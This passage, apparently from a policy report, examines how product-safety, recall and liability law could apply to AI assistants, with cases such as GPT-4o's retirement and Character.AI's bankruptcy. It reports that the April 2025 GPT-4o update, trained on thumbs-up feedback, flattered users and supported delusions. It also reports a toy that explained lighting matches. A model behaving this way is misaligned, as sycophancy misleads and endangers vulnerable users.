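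In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain what they were doing to protect children who use their chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had to describe, among other things, how they test for and monitor harm before and after release. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Such a study can compare companies' methods, which no outsider has been able to do, but it is done once and does not monitor harm continuously.

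California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a general-purpose assistant with memory, though providers may dispute this.

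The number of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. It could double because more users are in danger, because the assistant has more users, or because its detector has improved. A provider could also make the number look better by detecting fewer cases, although the law limits this somewhat by requiring evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Dividing referrals by the number of users would help. An independent check on a sample of conversations would help more, because it could estimate how many users the detector missed.

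The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, which seldom include assistants, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Article 55, which is more relevant to assistants, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health. A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of ten days for deaths and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health, and asks companies to identify the model and describe the chain of events.

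In principle, these AI Act reports would be the closest thing to an injury register for assistants. But the AI Office does not have to publish them, and a company that offers an assistant built on somebody else's model might have no duty under Article 55. Article 20 of the product safety regulation does not exempt such a company, because it applies to whoever places the product on the market.

### Conversation logs

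Unlike the makers of cushions and magnets, providers of assistants usually have a record of the use that preceded an injury. The CPSC has to reconstruct accidents from what people remember, and often fails. Its staff select roughly 7,000 NEISS cases for follow-up each year and complete investigations of about 750. A chat log can show what the user asked and what the assistant answered, along with the time, the model version and the number of weeks of prior use. OpenAI used data of this kind to estimate how many users are in distress.

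Logs are badly incomplete, though, because a provider rarely learns what happens to a user after a conversation. When a user who has been talking about suicide stops writing, she may have died, recovered or switched to a competitor. Hospitals and coroners know who was hurt but not what the chatbot wrote. Counting injuries properly requires linking the two sets of records, which makes the privacy problem serious.

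A database that matched hospital records with people's most private conversations would justifiably provoke much stronger opposition than NEISS-R, a national injury database, already has. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comment Letter on Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities* (2026) asked the agency to collect only the minimum data it needs and to keep participation voluntary. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers demanded that the agency suspend NEISS-R entirely, pointing out that fewer than 1% of NEISS cases require the follow-up for which identifying details are useful. The agency also improperly released information about some 30,000 people between 2017 and 2019, according to KFF Health News.

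Bulk matching is unnecessary for most purposes. An investigator could ask the patient, or the family after a death, for the relevant conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users download their own conversations, so the provider would not have to hand over anybody else's. The provider would only need to confirm which model version was running and which safeguards had triggered. This would work for hundreds of cases a year, which is enough to learn how injuries happen. Estimating injury rates would require a larger study, with consent and an independent body holding the linked data.

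Self-reporting also requires the provider to collect evidence against itself, knowing that plaintiffs' lawyers will read the results. The provider chooses the classifier and sets the confidence threshold for flagging messages. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its estimates voluntarily. Common definitions and outside audits would reduce the temptation for other companies to avoid looking for injuries. So would a rule, like the one for section 15(b) reports, that reporting an injury is not an admission of fault.

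### What an injury record should contain

The OECD's proposed common framework for reporting AI incidents has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. NEISS has fewer than 20 headings, and a form for nurses or grieving parents to complete should be even shorter. The following ten fields would fill the gaps that the bromide case exposes.

| Field | Why it matters | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and source of the report | Lets an analyst merge a hospital report and a lawsuit about the same person | Register |
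| Date of the harm, and dates and times of the relevant conversations | Identifies what was running at the time | User, family or log |
| Assistant, type of account and means of access | Separates a teen account from an adult one, and an app from a talking toy | User or provider |
| Model version, including hidden instructions, filters and memory settings | Does the work of a serial number | Provider |
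| Age group and known vulnerabilities | Reveals whether the harm falls on particular users | Hospital or family |
| Type and severity of harm, including psychiatric harm, and any treatment | Includes people who never went to an emergency department | Hospital, clinic or user |
| Relevant exchanges and length of use | Distinguishes one bad answer from weeks of reinforcement | User's own download |
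| Safeguards that triggered, and those that should have | Locates the failure | Provider, with an outside check |
| Other possible causes, such as illness, drugs or earlier attempts | Prevents the register from blaming the assistant for everything | Hospital or family |
| Strength of the causal link, and who judged it | Keeps suspicion separate from proof | Independent reviewer |

The provider should also report, for each model version, how many people used it each week and for how long, with separate figures for minors. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a version linked to 50 injuries was more dangerous than one linked to 20, or just had three times as many users.

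## Recalling or withdrawing an assistant

Suppose an injury register shows that one version of an assistant hurts far more people than the previous one. A lounger with that record would be recalled. American and EU law have detailed recall rules, but legislators wrote them for objects that customers can return. An assistant's provider can withdraw it from every user in an afternoon, including people who have come to depend on it.

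### American recall powers

The CPSC usually seeks recalls under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act. It must show a "substantial product hazard", which Congress defined as either a breach of a safety rule or a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Whether the risk is substantial depends partly on the pattern of the defect, its severity and the number of products sold. No CPSC rule covers assistants, so the agency would have to prove a defect. The number of users would strengthen its case, because a rare failure can still create a substantial risk when a billion people use the product.

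A company that loses at its hearing before the CPSC and has to repair, replace or refund its product must submit a plan for approval. In judging the plan, the agency has to consider whether the remedy "changes the intended functionality of the product". That clause could count against a provider that made its assistant safe by having it refuse every personal question.

Section 12 lets the CPSC sue in federal court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order a recall or any other temporary or permanent relief the public needs. Once it has sued, the agency can also issue its own orders without the usual hearing.

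The government used section 12 against the makers of all-terrain vehicles in 1987. The case ended the next year in court-approved agreements, under which the companies stopped selling three-wheeled models and agreed to keep dealers from selling adult-sized machines for children under 16. The agreements are a useful precedent for assistants because they let adult-sized machines stay on sale and changed only who was allowed to use them.

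Companies agree to nearly all American recalls without an order. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, a company that starts a recall within 20 working days of reporting a problem avoids a staff finding that its product is hazardous. Companies that resist risk bad publicity. In April 2021 the agency warned the public about a Peloton treadmill after a child's death. Peloton called the warning misleading, but less than three weeks later it agreed to recall about 125,000 machines. Zen Magnets fought its recall, which took nine years.

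Most of this bargaining power would disappear if an assistant were not an "article" under the Act, because a provider has little reason to negotiate with an agency that may have no authority over its product.

### European recall powers

The European Union regulation defines a recall as any measure "aimed at achieving the return" of a product that consumers already have. A withdrawal stops a product still in the supply chain from reaching consumers. Neither definition fits an assistant well. Users have nothing to return, so switching an assistant off looks more like a withdrawal, but it affects them like a recall in which every owner complies.

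The regulation gives consumers remedies in a recall but not in a withdrawal. Under Article 37, the company must offer a choice of at least two of the following: repair, a safe replacement of at least the same value and quality, or a refund. It may offer just one if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. A provider might call its shutdown a withdrawal to avoid these duties. An authority could fairly answer that it was a recall, because consumers had been using the product and the provider had taken it back.

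Under Article 35, a company must contact affected customers directly where it can, and otherwise publicise the recall as widely as possible. Article 36 requires the notice to carry the headline "Product safety recall" and to avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", which make a danger sound smaller. The notice must also tell people to stop using the product immediately. A provider could easily display it above a user's next conversation, whereas most manufacturers cannot reach their customers so directly.

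A refund is worth little to someone with a free account. The regulation requires an "adequate refund of the value" of the product, and at least the price paid, so a free user could argue that the assistant had some value to her, though she would have trouble putting a figure on it. A subscriber paying $20 a month has a clearer claim, but it is uncertain whether after two years she could recover the last $20 or all $480. American law allows a deduction for use after the first year, which would settle part of the question.

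Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious risk that affects the EU as a whole, and its AI Office may first try to agree a solution with the company. A company that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have used it yet.

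Article 93 applies to the model, whereas product safety law applies to the product that consumers use. Many companies may build on one model, so withdrawing it could shut down a coding tool and a language tutor along with the companion app that caused the harm. Withdrawing the model is therefore a poor remedy for a problem in one app, such as bad age checks, and is better suited to a danger in the model itself that no filter can contain.

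### What each remedy would mean for an assistant

A provider has more options than a lounger company, and most of them leave the service running.

| Step the provider takes | Closest remedy in product law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block a feature, such as romantic role-play | Repair | Users may get the same thing by asking for it differently |
| Bar an age group | Limits on who may buy, as with all-terrain vehicles | Depends on knowing users' ages |
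| Retire a model version and substitute another | Replacement | The substitute may have its own dangers, or suit users less well |
| Suspend the whole service | Order to stop distribution, or withdrawal | Everyone who used it safely loses it too |
| Refund subscribers | Refund | Removes no danger by itself and gives free users little or nothing |

The choice between blocking a feature, retiring a version and suspending the service should depend on where the failure occurs. If the assistant harms users only in long role-play sessions, blocking role-play is enough. Retiring the version makes sense when the harmful tendency affects all its conversations, as sycophancy does. Suspending the service is hard to justify if the provider has a safer version to offer instead.

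### How far a recall reaches

Recalls of physical goods rarely reach products that consumers already have. CPSC staff reported in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, mostly in shops and warehouses, but only about 6% of those in consumers' hands. At that rate, a recall of 3.3 million infant loungers in people's homes would deal with about 200,000. The true effect is probably somewhat better, since some owners throw a cheap product away without telling anyone.

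When a provider replaces a model on its own servers, the change reaches nearly all users, whether or not they have read a notice. But other companies that rent the same model for their apps may keep running it after the provider has removed it from its own apps.

Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run a copy. The developer cannot see, change or turn off these copies. In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, users had already copied the weights and posted them elsewhere.

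A developer could still "recall" a downloadable model in the legal sense. The EU definition requires only a measure aimed at getting the product back, so a public request to delete every copy might qualify even though it would have almost no effect. Authorities would do better to act against the websites that host the weights and the companies that build consumer products on them. Most people who use a downloadable model probably do so through an app, whose provider can switch to another model. After release, nobody can protect people who run a copy at home, so the developer has to test the model more strictly beforehand.

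### AI toys

A talking teddy bear combines a physical product with a software product that runs on a server. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a bear made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model, had told testers how to light matches and had discussed sexual topics. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales later that month, saying that it had strengthened the safeguards.

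Retailers have pulled some AI toys from their shelves, and California will pause sales of such toys from January 2027. Both steps keep new toys out of homes, but a child who already has one can keep talking to it. A recall might bring back 6% of the toys already sold. The company that supplies the model can do much more, because it can stop every toy that depends on its servers from talking by cutting the connection.

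OpenAI's decision could therefore reach further than any shop's. But OpenAI was enforcing its own rules, and a toy company can find another supplier or use a downloadable model. A regulator's order should cover both the toy's maker and the model's supplier, and bar the maker from reconnecting its toys until it has tested the new model. American regulators could establish jurisdiction more easily here, because a teddy bear is plainly an article.

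The CPSC would have to prove that a particular bear is defective. California's pause needs no such proof because it covers the whole category, but it also forces carefully designed toys off the market along with Kumma.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, the companion app in *Garcia*, is the largest test of an age restriction. The company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations by 25 November, about four weeks later (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it planned to lower that limit. The change affected about two million of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

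No authority had ordered the change, though the company was facing lawsuits and said that regulators had been asking questions. The change resembled a negotiated recall, except that no regulator had approved the plan. It was also narrower than the ban described in headlines, because the company kept a separate version for teenagers. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says this version has restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit.

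The restriction's effectiveness depended on how well the company knew its users' ages. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but also reported questions about the planned age checks. A teenager who had claimed to be 20 would keep full access unless the company detected the lie. The 10% figure has the same limitation, since the company could count only the minors it knew about or suspected.

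An age restriction is less complete than replacing a model, which affects every account, and it gives minors a reason to misstate their age. But even an imperfect restriction would protect many more children than a recall that depends on parents returning a toy.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the platform was still running but would close if nobody made a suitable offer. Subscriptions continued at the usual price. Users could export their data, and the company linked to support resources for anyone upset by the news.

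When an assistant's provider fails and its servers shut down, every user loses the product at once, whereas a failed heater company's heaters stay in people's homes with nobody left to repair them. The shutdown removes the assistant as completely as a perfectly successful recall would, but no authority has decided that users are better off without it, and the company's creditors and bidders largely determine the date.

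Character.AI has probably avoided a shutdown. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, its brand and its AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for assets that include a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology. A court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

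The buyer would receive the adult users' accounts and chat histories. Preserving these protects people who are attached to their characters, but the plan also alarmed state officials. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company now says that it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or their data. Those accounts still existed a year after the ban on open-ended chat for minors, so the ban had not led to the deletion of what children had already shared.

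The sale also complicates any later recall. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, which generally means that people with old claims must pursue the bankrupt company, not the buyer. But a new owner that runs the platform under the Character.ai brand should take on duties about future safety, because the EU definition of a manufacturer covers whoever has a product made and markets it under its own name or trademark. If a danger lay in technology that Disney had also licensed, an authority would have to deal with two companies.

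### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a provider withdrawing a model that people were attached to. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

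*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the nine days around the change from GPT-4o to a new model. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student had told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a similar reaction from a Japanese user, who said the bond was gone and that they had "cried all morning".

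These posts show real distress, but not how common it was. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, and every post used the protest's hashtag. Wu collected 61,846 posts, running until March 2026, but also searched by hashtag. Neither study measured injuries. People content with GPT-5 had no reason to post, and someone badly hurt might not have posted either.

OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models were now warmer and gave users more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates the model's following, because most people had free accounts and could not choose it. On a service with around 800 million weekly users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

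OpenAI presented GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT as a way to concentrate on the models most people used, not as a safety measure. Yet GPT-4o was the model in the Raine and Shamblin lawsuits, and Wu notes that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with it. If the plaintiffs are right about GPT-4o, OpenAI removed a defective model without any ruling on whether it was defective. A formal recall would have required OpenAI to explain the danger to users, but they mainly learned that the model was no longer popular.

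After OpenAI retired GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users, business and education customers could still use it inside customised assistants for another seven weeks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could also still use the model. Wu reports that OpenAI soon stopped offering them the version closest to the one in ChatGPT but kept an older one, from November 2024. Another company could therefore still offer GPT-4o to the public. A safety authority that ordered a withdrawal would have to cover those routes as well.

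### When withdrawal causes harm

Removing an assistant that people rely on can itself injure them. Someone who has confided in it every night for a year may lose their main source of comfort when they are at their worst. Lai's review of earlier cases gives this objection some support. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users described the closure as a death. Users of Replika, another companion app, had reacted similarly in 2023 when it removed erotic role-play but left the companions running. A repair that changes the character can therefore also feel like a loss.

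Product safety law gives little guidance on weighing the harm that withdrawing an assistant could do to its users. The CPSC does not have to compare the costs of a recall with its benefits, though it must find that ordering a remedy is in the public interest. A European recall notice must tell people to stop using the product immediately. That instruction makes sense for a faulty heater, but it could endanger a suicidal user who has nobody else to talk to.

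One reply is that the attachment is part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the reaction to losing GPT-4o as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a provider were allowed to keep a harmful version running because users loved it, the most manipulative product would be the hardest to withdraw.

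That is a good reason not to let attachment block a withdrawal, but it doesn't justify ignoring what happens to attached users, whom the withdrawal is supposed to protect. The description of their protest is also too sweeping. Some of the posts in Lai's study came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o, and Wu found that users made specific judgments about whether its successor was an adequate replacement. Grieving users can still be right that the new model does their job less well.

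Medicine has dealt for longer with the problem of withdrawing products that people depend on. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that patients had suffered serious harm, including suicide, after their doctors suddenly stopped their opioid painkillers, and it advised reducing the dose gradually. When Philips recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021, it told patients on life-supporting ventilators not to stop using them before talking to a doctor, because for some patients going without a machine was more dangerous than using a recalled one.

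A provider could withdraw an assistant in similar stages. It would immediately close the dangerous version to new users and known minors, and block the worst feature for everybody. It would give existing adult users an end date for their access, a shrinking daily usage limit and a copy of their conversations. It would offer human help to those who showed signs of crisis before ending their access.

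Whether a gradual withdrawal is safer than a sudden one depends on how dangerous the version is. At the earlier invented rate of 30 additional serious injuries a year per million vulnerable users, leaving the version fully available for four more weeks would cause about 2.3 injuries per million (30 × 4/52). If use fell steadily to zero over those weeks, it would cause about 1.2. The gradual withdrawal would then be safer if losing the assistant suddenly would injure at least two more people per million than losing it gradually. If the version were 100 times as dangerous, the gradual withdrawal would cause about 115 injuries per million, and the provider should switch the version off at once and put its effort into crisis support.

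The other side of that comparison is unknown because nobody has measured how many people a sudden withdrawal injures. Character.AI could have measured this when it reduced teenagers' access over four weeks, as could OpenAI during its two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o. A provider could still measure it by withdrawing an old version from randomly chosen adult users two weeks before everyone else. This would be acceptable only if the version were safe enough to keep running for the extra two weeks.

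Replacing an assistant is usually kinder to users than removing it. They keep their account, its memory and an assistant to talk to late at night, while the provider removes the tendency that made the old version dangerous. Some users will still be dissatisfied, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed, and a successor that imitates the old model's warmth too closely may make users dependent again.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the second time, it gave businesses seven extra weeks to move their customised assistants, while people who used the model as a companion got about two weeks' notice in all. This shows that a provider is likely to put its business customers first. A provider that offers companionship should have to write a withdrawal plan before release, as part of its hazard analysis, and set aside enough money to carry out the plan if the company fails.

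## Software that changes after release

Providers update their AI assistants all the time, and most users never notice. Product law mostly assumes that a product is finished when its maker first sells it. A European manufacturer analyses the risks before sale, and under the EU's 1985 liability directive it can escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose later. This is reasonable for a heater, because the maker cannot alter it after it leaves the warehouse, and if it becomes dangerous years later, the cause may well be wear or a bad repair.

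An AI assistant stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can change it after release. An update can remove a danger or create one overnight for every user, under the same product name. CPSC staff raised this problem in 2021 when they asked whether the next iteration of an AI product would still be safe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

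The problem arose in training, where OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

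The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the good results against the few testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

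The user trial was never likely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the assistant, and people like being flattered.

Many users quickly reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI had acknowledged the problem, and late that night it rewrote the model's hidden instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). Most people therefore had the bad version for about four days.

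Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when it could not measure the behaviour exactly. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. A hazard analysis from GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 would have been out of date about both the software and how people used it.

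### What a recall law would have added

OpenAI reversed its update faster than any authority could have ordered a recall. A recall law would have been more useful for dealing with what happened next.

Under Article 9 of the European Union regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem, inform consumers and notify the authorities. The regulation had applied for four months when OpenAI released the update. Whether the update made ChatGPT legally "dangerous" is debatable, since nobody has counted the injuries from the four days it was available. But OpenAI wrote that such behaviour can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which comes close to acknowledging a reason to believe the product was dangerous.

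OpenAI's two blog posts were unusually candid, but most ChatGPT users do not read the company's blog. Suppose a man stopped taking his medicine on the Saturday because ChatGPT had praised the idea. The rollback fixed the software but did not change his decision. He needed a message inside ChatGPT saying that its replies between certain dates had been too agreeable and that he should check any medical decision with a doctor. OpenAI could have shown that message to exactly the accounts that had used the faulty version.

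OpenAI mentioned no report to a safety authority in either account. An authority that received one could have asked other providers whether they also trained their models on thumbs-up data. The CPSC did something similar when it investigated infant loungers as a class.

At the earlier hypothetical rate of 30 additional injuries a year per million vulnerable users, a version that ran for four days would cause about 0.3 per million, far too few for injury surveillance to detect, so investigators would have to test the version itself, including its weights, hidden instructions and filters. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but a description of a model is a poor substitute for a working copy. Requiring providers to preserve withdrawn versions would cost little compared with training them, and providers would not have to keep anyone's conversations.

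Recall duties could make providers slower to roll back updates if every rollback brought bad publicity and a record with the regulator. This is a real drawback, though carmakers have faced the same incentive for years and still issue software recalls.

### Recalls of vehicle software

In American car safety law, a software update that fixes a safety defect is a recall even if no car goes to a garage. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every model it had built with any version of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The recall covered an estimated 2,031,220 cars, according to *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

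The defect was Autopilot's failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Tesla said in its filing that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to the recall.

Tesla's update made the warnings larger on some models, watched drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and was stricter about attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a simpler way to switch the system on, intended to stop drivers from thinking it was still steering when it was not.

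Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the recall. The simpler switch was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that the company had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

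Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little unless we know how far the repaired cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore demanded weekly mileage with and without the fix. For each car, it also wanted the software version, the dates Tesla sent and installed the update, and the number of penalties the driver had received. A safety authority would need similar records from an AI assistant's provider, showing who had which version, for how long, and what the safeguards did.

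The letter also asked about two other updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one for high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Tesla had released both outside the recall, although they related to problems NHTSA had raised with it. An AI assistant's provider could similarly rewrite its hidden instructions after each complaint without announcing it. Users would benefit, but nobody outside the company would learn how often fixes had been needed.

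Driverless cars are closer to assistants in that the company runs the whole fleet and can update it without asking anyone. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that might drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had installed the fix before it filed the recall, so the filing mainly served to tell the regulator and the public what had gone wrong. It also gave outsiders a claim to check, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo said it had updated the software.

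To complete a repair, an update therefore has to reach every car, or every account, and also fix the problem. NHTSA could test cars on a track to see whether an update had worked. A test of whether an assistant has stopped encouraging delusions would be harder to design, but the regulator's method of comparing the old and new versions under the conditions in which people misuse them would also suit assistants.

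### Substantial modification

EU product safety law has a rule for products that change. Under Article 13 of the regulation, a physical or digital modification is substantial if it affects safety and meets three conditions:

- the initial risk assessment did not foresee the change;
- the change altered the nature of the hazard, created a new one or increased the risk;
- consumers did not make the change themselves, or have it made, for their own use.

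The April 2025 update seems to qualify. It worsened an existing hazard, consumers did not make the change, and an initial assessment could hardly have foreseen the effect of a reward signal that OpenAI had not yet added.

Article 13 applies to a person "other than the manufacturer" who substantially modifies a product. It is meant for a workshop that converts bicycles to electric power, or a company that retrains somebody else's model and offers the result to the public. Such a business takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the product's overall safety. A provider that updates its own assistant is already the manufacturer, so Article 13 adds nothing to its duties.

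The European Commission also seems to have had in mind changes made by someone other than the original manufacturer. Its guidelines refer to substantial modification "by any natural or legal person", which sounds broader, but the Commission adds that the result counts as a new product from a different manufacturer.

Other duties partly fill the gap. Article 9 requires a manufacturer to keep its technical documentation up to date, for example, according to the Commission, when a product's composition changes. A provider must also make only safe products available, and it makes its assistant available again every day. These duties should be enough to require a new analysis after a dangerous update, but they do not clearly require one before the update, when it would have helped in April 2025.

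The first condition also has a loophole, because a change is not substantial if the provider foresaw it in the initial assessment. A provider could write that "the model's personality may change" and claim to have foreseen almost anything. Authorities should accept that a change was foreseen only if the provider also assessed its dangers.

### Updates and liability in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with updates much more directly. It treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. An AI assistant's provider can do this for as long as it runs the service.

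A manufacturer cannot use the traditional defence that a defect arose after sale if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. A user harmed by the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would not have had to show that the model was already sycophantic at launch. The Directive creates no duty to issue updates, but a provider that leaves a known danger in place can be liable for the resulting harm.

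Control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts can consider what was scientifically known at any time during the period of control, so a provider cannot rely only on what experts knew at launch. This is harsher than the rule for a heater, but it is fair because the provider can still act on what researchers learn after launch.

The Directive also protects companies that fix their products. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better version exists, and under the preamble this rule covers updates. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o would therefore not by itself prove that the withdrawn version was defective, but its published explanation for the return would be much stronger evidence.

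Older assistants may still fall under the old directive, because the new one covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) ChatGPT has been available since 2022, so OpenAI could argue that the old rules still apply to it. But according to the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment the manufacturer makes the change. The first substantial update after the cut-off should therefore bring an old assistant under the new Directive, though a minor update would not.

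A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. Without that rule, a provider that launched an assistant in 2027 could escape most claims from 2037 onwards, even if it had changed the assistant the week before.

Much therefore depends on what "substantial" means, and the Directive's definition comes from product safety law and has the same loophole. Under the European Commission's guidelines, each unit of a product is placed on the market separately, but an assistant has no obvious units. If each account were a unit, two people who received the same harmful reply on the same day could have different rights because one had signed up a month earlier. Treating each model version as the product would make more sense.

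Claimants will also need evidence of what changed. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court requires it to, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the duty to hand over evidence covers only what the company has at its disposal. A provider that routinely deletes old versions may have nothing to hand over, which is another reason to require providers to preserve them.

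### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same problem with medical software that keeps learning. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a range of future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, which is still required for significant changes outside the plan.

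Take software that looks for strokes in brain scans. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. (The figures are invented.)

A similar plan for an assistant could allow updates to the assistant's knowledge and tone, provided that a user's hint about the answer she wants shifts its conclusions by no more than five percentage points. It could require the provider to restore the previous version within a day if later tests showed a larger shift. The plan would not cover letting minors use romantic role-play.

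The comparison between a stroke detector and an AI assistant is weaker than it looks, because the detector has one job and each scan has a right answer. A plan for changing an assistant can limit only what the developer thought to measure. If OpenAI had written one in March 2025 using its existing tests, the April update would probably have complied, since none of the tests covered sycophancy. The plan would also have needed a rule for what to do when expert testers think something is wrong but can't yet say what.

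A change plan also needs someone to approve it, and the EU regulation has no advance approval for consumer products. Article 13's exception for foreseen changes resembles a change plan that the company approves for itself.

### When an update should require a new hazard analysis

A law that requires a new hazard analysis after a change has to specify which changes count.

| Trigger | Main cost | Main loophole |
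|---|---|---|
| Every change | Delays urgent fixes and turns the analysis into routine paperwork | Misses changes the provider did not make, such as a growing memory of the user |
| A new model | Few analyses, but each is large | The provider can keep the old name through major updates |
| A measured shift in behaviour | Many tests of every version | Misses gradual drift and anything nobody tests |

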